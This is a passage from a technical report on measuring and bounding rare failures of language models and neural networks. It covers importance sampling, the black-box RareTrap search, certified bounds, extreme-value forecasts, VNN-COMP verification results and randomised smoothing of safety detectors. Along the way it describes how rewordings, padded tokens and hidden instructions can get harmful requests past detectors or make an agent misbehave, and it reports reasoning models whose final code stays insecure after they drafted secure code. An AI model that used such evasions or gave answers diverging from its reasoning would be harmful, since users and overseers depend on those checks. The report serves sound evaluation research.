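gRoMA extends the result to a whole category, such as all pictures of pedestrians. It draws a random set of pictures that the network classifies correctly, averages their RoMA scores and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Levy and Perl note that this inequality gives the sample size for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but do not calculate it. Even if the average estimated failure rate were zero, the developer would need ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 billion billion pictures. A simple count with no failures would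 need 4.6 billion. The inequality is so demanding here because it doesn't use the fact that rare failures vary little from sample to sample.

The margin also covers only the choice of pictures, not errors in RoMA's fitted curves. gRoMA leaves out pictures that the network already gets wrong, so its score measures how well correct answers withstand small changes, not the failure rate in use. Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system but report no measured failure rate for it.

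The first stage does not depend on these tools. An authority could set a limit of 1 harmful reply in 100,000 and accept as evidence 300,000 independently judged requests that produced no harmful replies, without fitting a curve. For much lower limits, a developer would need either a proof or a method such as importance sampling, which makes the rare failures occur more often in testing and then corrects the estimate for that.

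## Estimating the probability of rare language-model outputs

A plain test records only whether each answer was a failure. But a language model also computes a probability for every token it might write, and several recent methods use those probabilities to estimate failure rates too low to detect with a test of practical size.

Angell and colleagues tested five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on 313 harmful requests, and all five gave harmful answers to many more requests when asked repeatedly. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

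| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model gives its most probable answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 answers per request, it looked more dangerous.

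Seeing a failure once takes far fewer samples than measuring its rate. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000, then 30,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, but estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the same gap for models that reproduce passages of their training data almost word for word.

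### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a modified model that fails often, then corrects for the modification. For a fixed request, let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the modified model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts x as a failure and 0 otherwise. The original model's failure rate is

Σ p(x) · h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x).

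The right-hand side is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x) over answers from the modified model. The operator therefore samples from the modified model, counts each failure as p(x) / q(x) instead of 1, and averages. The software computes p(x) and q(x) by multiplying the probabilities each model assigns to the successive tokens of x.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the modified model once in five, with every failing answer 2,000 times as probable as before. About 100 of 500 draws from the modified model will be failures. Each has a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million draws for the same precision, and 500 plain draws would contain no failures 95% of the time.

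In practice the weights vary from answer to answer, which reduces the saving. Angell and colleagues made their modified models by steering, which means shifting a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more probable. They then blended the steered model with the original so that every answer the original could give remained possible. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000.

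The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, two faults that appear in answers to harmless questions. The efficiency gain was largest where the fault was rarest.

These checks cover only rates that plain sampling could confirm. When Angell and colleagues compared the two methods on harmful requests, they left out every request for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. Their estimates for some other requests are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked those against an independent figure.

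### Failures that the modified model misses

An ideal modified model would give only failing answers and multiply the probability of each by the same factor. A single draw from it would give the exact failure rate. Nobody can build this model without already knowing the rate, and a poor substitute can give a badly wrong estimate that looks precise.

Suppose the refund agent fails on a certain request once in 10,000 times. In half of these failures it insults the customer, and in the other half it politely gives dangerous advice. The modified model insults the customer in one answer out of five, but gives the dangerous advice only once in 10 million. In 500 draws, the operator will see about 100 insults, each with a weight of 0.00025, and will almost certainly see no dangerous advice. The estimate will be about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. The weights will all be similar, so the operator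 will see no sign of a problem in the results.

The dangerous advice will turn up in about one in 20,000 such experiments, and its weight of 500 will push the estimate above 100%. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the right rate over all experiments. But an operator who runs it once will nearly always get an estimate that is too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to reduce this risk. They train the modified model in small steps to make the failure more common, and penalize it for moving its token probabilities away from the original's. The penalty increases when the importance weights become too uneven. If the penalty is too weak, the model settles on a few ways of failing and the estimates collapse, but too strong a penalty leaves failures too rare to measure.

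The training needs a substitute signal that rises as the failure becomes more likely, but it does not need examples of the failure, which may be unavailable if the failure is very rare. For an agent that might delete important data without permission, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command itself. Some of the resulting deletions would be permitted, which wastes samples but does little harm. A signal that missed some kinds of unauthorised deletion would be worse, because the penalty cannot recover failures that the signal misses.

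The method was tested on 319 events whose probability could be found another way. Most were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a short output. The reference figure for these came from generating ordinary outputs and, at each step until the token appeared, adding the probability that it would come next. Every output contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears, so this works for events as rare as one in a billion.

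The experiment on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, used tokens that had between a 1 in 100 million and a 1 in 10 million chance of appearing in a 50-token output. The method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate these probabilities to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training each modified model took another 38,400 outputs. Even including this training, the method used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling.

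For more common events, training can take more computation than it saves. One test estimated how often "the", "was" and "and" appeared in that order within ten tokens, which happens about once in 390 outputs. The method used about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling. For such three-word sequences, it began to use less computation than plain sampling at a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. For single tokens of similar rarity, the method needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters, as on the smaller model, GPT-2.

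Yang and colleagues also criticise the common practice of scoring such methods by their average squared relative error. An estimate of zero scores only 1 on this measure, whereas an estimate ten times too high scores 81. The measure therefore favours methods that underestimate, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety claim. Yang and colleagues instead measure error in orders of magnitude and treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

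These results are the best evidence so far that importance sampling can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. But the probability of a word appearing is easier to estimate than that of a harmful reply, because the word provides an obvious training signal. A harmful reply can take many forms, and nobody has a list of them.

### Models behind an interface

Importance sampling needs the token probabilities of both models, which companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's answers. RareTrap looks for rare prompts instead of rare answers to one prompt.

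The method converts random numbers into 40-token strings from a small open model's vocabulary, sends 1,000 of these prompts to the model under test, and ranks the answers by severity. It keeps the top 10%, makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and accepts a new prompt only if its answer is at least as severe as the cutoff for that top 10%. This produces a second set of 1,000 prompts whose answers all meet the cutoff. The process repeats until enough answers cross the chosen limit. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

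With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the limit was 20,000 tokens per answer. The cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the answers reached the limit, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 answers. Plain sampling with the same number of answers would have found only one or two that reached the limit. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort reached the limit about once in 76 prompts.

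In 16 of 40 tests on open models, the researchers stopped after 200 plain samples because the limit was so easy to reach. Those estimates therefore did not use RareTrap. In four other cases, they compared RareTrap with plain sampling, and the averages agreed.

The method relies on a severity score that rises gradually, as it does for length and repetition, the two faults the researchers studied. A score for harm may not rise gradually, because an agent can go directly from a normal reply to a dangerous one. The prompts are also unlike anything a customer would write. Building them from a different small model changed one estimate from 54.5% to 0.93%. The researchers warn against reading the results as failure rates in actual use.

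### Bounds that are certain for one prompt

All of these methods give estimates, which can be wrong by chance, but for a single prompt one can calculate a bound on the probability without this random error.

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. Its root is the empty answer, and each branch adds one token. The probability of any partial answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. A program that explores part of the tree can add up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Their total is a lower bound on the failure rate, because unexplored answers can only increase the total.

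An upper bound is much harder to establish. The program has to count every answer it has not explored as harmful, so the bound is 1 minus the total probability of the answers it has found to be harmless. If it has checked answers that make up 90% of the probability, the upper bound cannot be below 10%. For a bound of 1 in 100,000, it would have to check answers that make up 99.999%.

Suppose an answer contains 30 places where the model chooses between two equally likely words. The model can then give about a billion different answers, each with a probability of about one in a billion. Finding one harmful answer shows that the probability of a harmful answer is at least about one in a billion. Showing that it is at most 1 in 100,000 requires checking all but about 10,000 of the billion answers, unless the program can rule out whole branches at once.

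Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer. Their program first explores branches that are probable and whose internal activations in the model are similar to those of known harmful answers. If this similarity is a poor guide, the bound will be lower than it could have been, but still true. They also assume that a harmful partial answer stays harmful whatever follows, which makes harm a safety property in the formal sense. The program can then count the probability of a whole branch as soon as the text on it becomes harmful.

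For a request about explosives to Llama-3.2-3B, generating 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful output. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful outputs, giving a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2%. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower bound was 2 in 100 trillion. The true rate may be much higher, so a tiny lower bound doesn't show that the model is safe. If the true rate equalled the bound, a million requests a month would produce one harmful output in almost 4 million years. In both cases, an output counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed phrases, so a refusal that mentioned one would have counted too.

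In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability. Their program always extends the most probable unfinished answer. They prove that no other order can resolve every unfinished answer above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model, where each run gives the next token's probabilities. The bounds are valid whenever the operator stops the program.

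The experiments covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts combined ordinary test requests with instructions designed to provoke bad answers, and the answers were limited to 16 or 32 tokens. In the test for toxic language, the lower and upper bounds on the failure rate averaged 76% and 98% across the prompts for Llama-3.3-70B, and 21% and 43% for Qwen3-30B. The gap between the bounds, more than a fifth of the total probability in both cases, is the probability that the program left unresolved after an average of about 500 to 600 steps per prompt.

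Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "safe" if the model answers it acceptably at least 90% of the time. By this standard, Qwen3-30B was certainly safe on 74 of the 300 toxicity prompts and certainly "risky" on 93, while the other 133 could not be classified either way. A safe prompt can still have a failure rate of 10%, which is 10,000 times the refund agent's target for harmful replies. In most cases, the program cannot establish a much lower upper bound on the failure rate with these settings, because at each step it ignores the least probable tokens, with a total probability of up to 1%, and has to treat them as possible failures.

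BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a program that drew random answers, and took fewer steps. Both programs had to prove their verdicts with certainty, which the random-answer program did by adding up the probabilities of the different answers it had drawn. An ordinary statistical test needs much less computation. After 29 random answers without a failure, an operator can be 95% confident that a prompt is "safe" in this sense, and 29 answers of 32 tokens take at most 928 steps. Certainty about one prompt is probably worth the extra computation only when the answers are short or the model has very few plausible ways to continue.

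For the refund agent, a command to the payment system might qualify because it is short and has a fixed format. For a given conversation, the program could bound the probability that the next command pays more than $500. But a payment gate would give a stronger guarantee for every conversation.

Models that reason at length before answering can produce too many different chains of reasoning to explore them all. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled the chains and calculated bounds only for the answer that follows each one. They tested two reasoning models on programming tasks. In 22% of the cases where the first model drafted secure code in its reasoning, its final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure. For the second model, the figure was 49%.

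### Forecasting the worst request

An operator also needs to know the risk from requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability of a harmful answer to each request in a test set, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of requests.

The forecast comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest values of the score −log(−log p) follow the Gumbel pattern, where p is a request's probability of a harmful answer. Under this assumption, −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold, where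 Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds. They fit this relationship to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose one request in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in a million of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ Q has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in rarity also multiplies it by two thirds, it falls to about 1.19 for one request in a million. The refund agent's riskiest request in a typical month would then have about a 6.5% chance of producing a harmful reply, although no request in a test of 1,000 would be likely to produce one.

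Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another model, for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of model and sample size, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

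To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues have since replaced this with estimates from importance sampling. They used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and found close agreement. This test was easier because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and could contain rewordings of the same requests.

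The extrapolation is also reliable only if the riskiest requests in the test are of the same kind as the riskiest in use. If one request in 50,000 contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent misbehave, a test of 900 requests has a 98% chance of including no such request, in which case the ten highest scores contain no information about it. Jones and colleagues also assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test set, which attackers can violate by adapting to the agent's answers.

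### Estimates from the network's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to estimate failure rates by reasoning about a network's weights, without running the network on samples. ARC calls this a heuristic argument. Like a proof, a heuristic argument uses the structure of the network, but it may treat quantities as unrelated until there is reason to think otherwise. Its conclusion is therefore an estimate that further analysis can change.

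Many artificial neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input to such a neuron follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling, with a standard error of 0.001, would take about 340,000 samples.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend this to a whole network. They start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. They track averages, how neurons vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the distribution is from a normal distribution. They leave out most cumulants above a chosen order, which makes the calculation feasible but approximate.

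For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer, which is what a safety application would need. In theory, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the advantage also grows in proportion to the width of the network.

But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs were random numbers. Training creates relationships between neurons that the method ignores, which may make its estimates inaccurate for trained networks. Its accuracy is proven only on average over random networks, not for any particular one. The inputs and the definition of failure must also be mathematical formulas. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as suitable cases, and do not list customers' messages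 or harmful replies.

Work on actual language models has started with a simpler problem, which Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton posed in 2025 as "low probability estimation". The task is to estimate how often a particular token is the model's most probable next one when prompts are drawn at random from a formally defined distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies this for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over prompts often fails for the rarest tokens, because the search finds no prompt that triggers them and the estimate is therefore zero. The paper proposes searching through the model's internal activations instead, and a scoring rule that compares methods fairly even when some estimates are zero.

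### The judge, the requests and the weights

These methods all measure how often a judge or a fixed rule would call an output a failure. If the judge misses polite but dangerous advice, a more efficient search will not reveal it. False alarms can distort the estimate more than in a plain test. In the example with 500 draws, each of the 400 acceptable answers has a weight of about 1.25, so wrongly flagging just one raises the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 26 in 10,000. The operator can catch such a mistake by having people read the roughly 100 flagged answers, which is a day's work.

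Choosing which requests to test is a greater difficulty, because a precise estimate for one request is little help in predicting the probability for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request 25 times, without asking it to make the rewordings trick the models being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

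Property (b), the limit on harmful replies, covers all the requests that customers send, but importance sampling over answers helps find only rare answers, not rare requests. Long conversations add to the problem because the operator would also need a realistic model of how customers respond to the agent.

Most of the methods also need the model's weights, or at least its token probabilities, and a shop that rents its model through an interface has neither. The model's developer has both but lacks access to the shop's customers, instructions and tools, so the shop and the developer would have to work together to estimate the refund agent's failure rate this way.

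## Proving a property of a neural network

Even the most efficient sampling leaves almost all inputs untested. A proof shows that for every input in a stated set, the network's output lies in an allowed set. For the shop's fraud-score network, the inputs might be all orders of $20 to $50 returned within 30 days, and the allowed outputs all scores below 0.5. If the network also uses the customer's history, there are too many such orders to check one at a time, so the proof must cover whole ranges of values at once.

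### A proof by hand

The method is easiest to follow on a very small network. This one has two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its two neurons are of a common type called ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₂ − h₁

The claim is that y is at least 0.1 for all of these inputs.

The simplest approach is to carry the ranges through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so h₁ does too. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and so does h₂. These ranges give y a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is correct but too weak to prove the claim. The bound combines the smallest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.4, with the largest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.6, and x₁ cannot have both values at once.

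One remedy is to split the range of x₁ at 0.5. In the lower half, h₁ is at most 0.4 and h₂ is at least 0.5. In the upper half, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at least 0.6. In both halves y is at least 0.1, which proves the claim. Splitting x₁ into four parts would raise this lower bound to 0.15.

The other remedy is to keep the formulas as well as the ranges. Both neurons always receive a positive input here, so they pass it on unchanged, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. This gives the true minimum of y, 0.2, without splitting.

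Formulas become less exact when a neuron's input can be positive or negative. If x₂ may go up to 0.5, then x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.5, and h₁ is no longer a straight-line function of the inputs. A verification tool replaces h₁ with a straight line that is never below it in this range, (5/6)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). This gives a bound on y of 0.167, although the true minimum is still 0.2. The tool can close the gap by splitting on the neuron, which means treating positive and negative inputs to it separately. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, y is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2, and if it is negative, h₁ is zero and y is at least 0.5.

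Bound propagation carries ranges or formulas through a network, and branch-and-bound splits a problem until the bounds settle every part. Both are sound. A bound that is too weak doesn't show whether the claim is true, so tools also search for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. With enough time, branch-and-bound settles any claim of this kind about a ReLU network, apart from rounding errors. But each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce a million billion cases. Exact verification is computationally hard in general, and good tools depend on bounds tight enough to rule out most cases early.

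### The 2025 verification competition

Researchers compare their tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, of which 16 counted towards the main ranking. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Some examples show the range:

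| Network's task | Property to prove | Parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise pilots how to avoid a collision | The advice obeys a rule throughout a range of positions and speeds | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | The class stays the same throughout a box around a sentence and its rewordings | 4,000 | 30 |
| Classify pictures with a small transformer | The label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
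| Classify pictures with VGG-16, a well-known older network | The label stays correct if between one and all of the pixels change slightly | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

The time limits were short, at 20 seconds for each chatbot problem, 100 for each small transformer and 116 for each collision problem. When researchers first studied the collision networks, some of the proofs took days. A correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150.

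Seven tools finished the competition. The table gives their results on the 16 main sets, where the highest possible score was 1,600.

| Tool | Score | Properties reported as proved | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict check | The same, with a small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
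| PyRAT | 1,228 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools are converging on a design that runs bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. The scores do not measure what share of ordinary problems a tool can solve, because the people who supplied the problems often removed the easy ones. The team behind α,β-CROWN supplied at least four of the 16 main problem sets.

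The last two columns differ because of rounding. The organisers ran every counterexample again on their own machine, and some inputs that broke a property on one type of hardware did not break it on another. In the second count, they also accepted counterexamples that came within a millionth of breaking the property, so more "proved" answers were counted as wrong.

Many of the errors come from SobolBox, which samples inputs and is not claimed to be sound. NNV also used a statistical method on some larger networks. But NeuralSAT and CORA are meant to give proofs, so their errors matter more, even if some properties failed only by a rounding error. An engineer can guard against rounding by proving a slightly stricter property than necessary, for example that the fraud score stays below 0.499 instead of 0.5.

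A margin does not protect against bugs in the tool. One set of problems tests for such bugs with networks whose counterexamples are made deliberately hard to find, so any "proved" answer is probably a mistake. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to produce a certificate that a separate program can check. An operator would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the tool that found the proof.

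### Networks that steer a machine

In VNN-COMP, each property concerns a single run of the network. A network that steers a car or a drone runs many times a second, and each output affects its next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 problems of this kind. In one, a car follows another that suddenly brakes, and the tool has to prove that the distance between them stays safe for the next five seconds. All four tools proved this in about three seconds or less.

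Longer or more complicated manoeuvres are much harder to verify. Any overestimate of where the machine might be becomes part of the input range for the next step, so the overestimate can keep growing. One problem is to prove that a drone, starting anywhere in a given range of positions and speeds, settles at the right height within five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to split the starting range into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting range a hundredth as wide in each dimension. No tool has solved a spacecraft-docking problem in which the speed limit depends on the distance, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe.

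These networks have fewer than a thousand neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts have hardly changed since 2025. How a network was trained can matter more than which tool analyses it. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, and 2.3 seconds to verify one that its developers had trained on whole ranges of inputs.

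The result also depends on how the machine is modeled. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range in time. The fourth, immrax, found a violation because it models the controller as reacting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. Both results can be correct for their own models, so an engineer has to know which model matches the real pendulum.

### Averaging over noise

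Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and takes a vote among the outputs, without analysing the network's internals. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network.

It works because a small change to the input has little effect on the cloud of noisy copies. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard result for images in 2019. If a network gives the right label to a share p of the noisy copies, and somebody then moves the input by a distance d, the share is still at least

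Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, with p = 99% and σ = 0.5, the right label keeps its majority for any change smaller than 1.16. This distance is called the certified radius. Since p has to be estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence level. In return, the method works for a network of any size, including one that its user can reach only through an interface.

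*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safety detectors, which are language models instructed to recognise harmful requests. The aim is to prove that an attacker cannot get a harmful request past the detector by replacing a few tokens. In one version, the noise masks each token with a probability of 10%.

If the attacker replaces d tokens, a noisy copy of the new request can match a copy of the old one only if the noise has masked all d of them. This happens with a probability of 0.1ᵈ. In the worst case, the detector flags none of the copies that reveal a replaced token. If it flagged a share p of the original copies, it therefore still flags at least

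p − (1 − 0.1ᵈ).

For two replaced tokens and p = 99.9%, this is only 0.9% of the copies. There would be no guarantee if a majority of the copies had to be flagged. Chen and colleagues therefore count a request as harmful if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of the copies, or about one in 22,000. They chose this threshold using harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on an independent set. When they raised the threshold to 10%, the average certified radius fell to zero.

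With the low threshold, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of about two tokens on 50 harmful requests. The calculation used a million noisy copies of each request and a confidence level of 99%. It needs such large samples because the guarantee shrinks quickly as more tokens are replaced. To certify four replaced tokens, the detector would have to flag at least 99.9946% of the copies, and showing this would take about 85,000 copies even if it flagged every one. This version cannot certify five replaced tokens at any sample size, because the guaranteed share falls below the threshold.

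A radius of two tokens is small, but a much larger one would make little sense for these requests, because the researchers judged that replacing about three tokens, on average, was enough to remove the harmful meaning. A more serious problem is that the number of replaced tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. An attacker can reword a whole request without changing what it asks for, and the certificate does not cover this. In a separate test, where the attacker works in a padded area after the start of the request, the average radius for a Llama-3-8B detector was 6.4 tokens, while the attacks in the same paper added 20.

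Certifying every request to the refund agent, using a million copies of each, would take a trillion runs of the detector each month. The result would cover only the detector's verdict, not the agent's reply. If the detector doesn't recognise the original request as harmful, there is no detection to certify.

### How far proofs reach into transformers

Language models are transformers, which are networks built around a step called attention. For each position in a text, attention scores the other positions it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information at those positions. The conversion, called softmax, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Changing one score therefore changes every weight, which makes tight bounds hard to find.

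In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solve one part of this problem exactly. Given a range for each score and a fixed value for each position, they find the lowest possible weighted average. They prove that some worst case has every score at one end of its range. To find it, one sorts the positions by value and tries each cutoff, giving the highest possible scores to the positions below it and the lowest possible scores to the rest.

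For example, if three positions have the values 1, 2 and 5 and each score can lie between 0 and 1, the average is lowest, at about 2.04, when the first two scores are 1 and the third is 0. Finding this minimum takes four trials instead of eight. With 128 positions, it takes 129 trials instead of 2¹²⁸.

The exact step helped considerably on small models. In one model for pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, it raised the share of correctly classified pictures that had a proof from 20% to 78%, with each pixel allowed to change by 3% of its range. With all ten digits, that share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. A more complete model classified 71% of pictures of clothing correctly, and the share of all pictures that had a proof rose from 5.6% to 14% when each pixel could change by 2%.

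All of these models had a single attention layer. Bounds usually loosen with every further layer, for the same reason that the ranges failed in the hand calculation. For example, if a layer only rotates two values by 45 degrees, the set of possible outputs is as large as the set of inputs, but a box drawn around it is up to 1.41 times as wide. If the tool keeps only the box at each step, its range after 20 such layers is about 1,000 times too wide. Keeping the formulas removes this error, but every softmax and every undecided neuron adds its own approximation, which later layers can magnify in the same way.

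Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list several sources of slack that remain even within one layer. Their method treats the scores as independent of one another and of the values, and it adds up worst cases that no single input could produce together. Exact methods avoid such slack, but they work only on small cases and do not scale to ordinary softmax attention. The transformers in VNN-COMP had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100,000 times as many parameters. For models of that size, the available guarantees concern something else, such as a filter around the model, a distribution of prompts or the log of an agent's actions.

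### Proofs built on an explanation

A tool that treats a network as a list of multiplications cannot use knowledge of what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs with such knowledge, drawn from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers.

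"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" trains 151 very small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The aim is to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than stability near a few of them. In the trained models, attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, so the largest number dominates and the model copies it to the output.

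There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This is also a proof, but a long one. The researchers compared it with 101 shorter strategies, which use the explanation to cover many inputs with one calculation. Three of the 102 show the trade-off:

| Strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
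| Check the model's parts on simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention weights | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second strategy uses a theorem that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third strategy makes the proof another 16 times shorter, but its bound is far below the models' real accuracy.

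The researchers could not shorten the proofs much further, because small errors accumulated. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple pattern approximates the product with only a small error. But computing the product takes time, so the researchers approximated each matrix separately, which left a small unexplained remainder in each. In practice these remainders mostly do not reinforce one another. Nobody could explain why in a form that a proof could use, so the proof had to assume the worst combination. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

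This happened in a one-layer model, and larger models have many more places for such remainders to build up. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of assuming the worst case, as in the heuristic arguments of ARC, which funded the project.

Other researchers have since used compact proofs to judge explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams whose accounts of how a network solved the same algorithmic task could not both be true. A compact proof offers a way to choose between such accounts, since a more faithful explanation should lead to a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also wrote that nobody yet knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. For now, the method is more useful for testing what researchers understand about small networks than for assuring a product.

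### Stable answers and harmless ones

Most properties that tools prove about networks concern stability near given inputs, meaning that a label stays the same if a picture or a sentence changes slightly. This is useful against some attacks, but a stable answer can be wrong, since a detector that called every request harmless would also be perfectly stable.

The chatbot problems in VNN-COMP come closest to the refund agent, but the proofs cover only part of the chatbot. One set of sentences contains medical questions, and another contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The tools prove that the small network gives the same answer for every list in a box around the lists for a sentence and its rewordings. They prove nothing about the language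 model, so a new rewording may fall outside the box. The small network also only classifies incoming sentences, so the proof does not rule out dangerous medical advice in the chatbot's replies.

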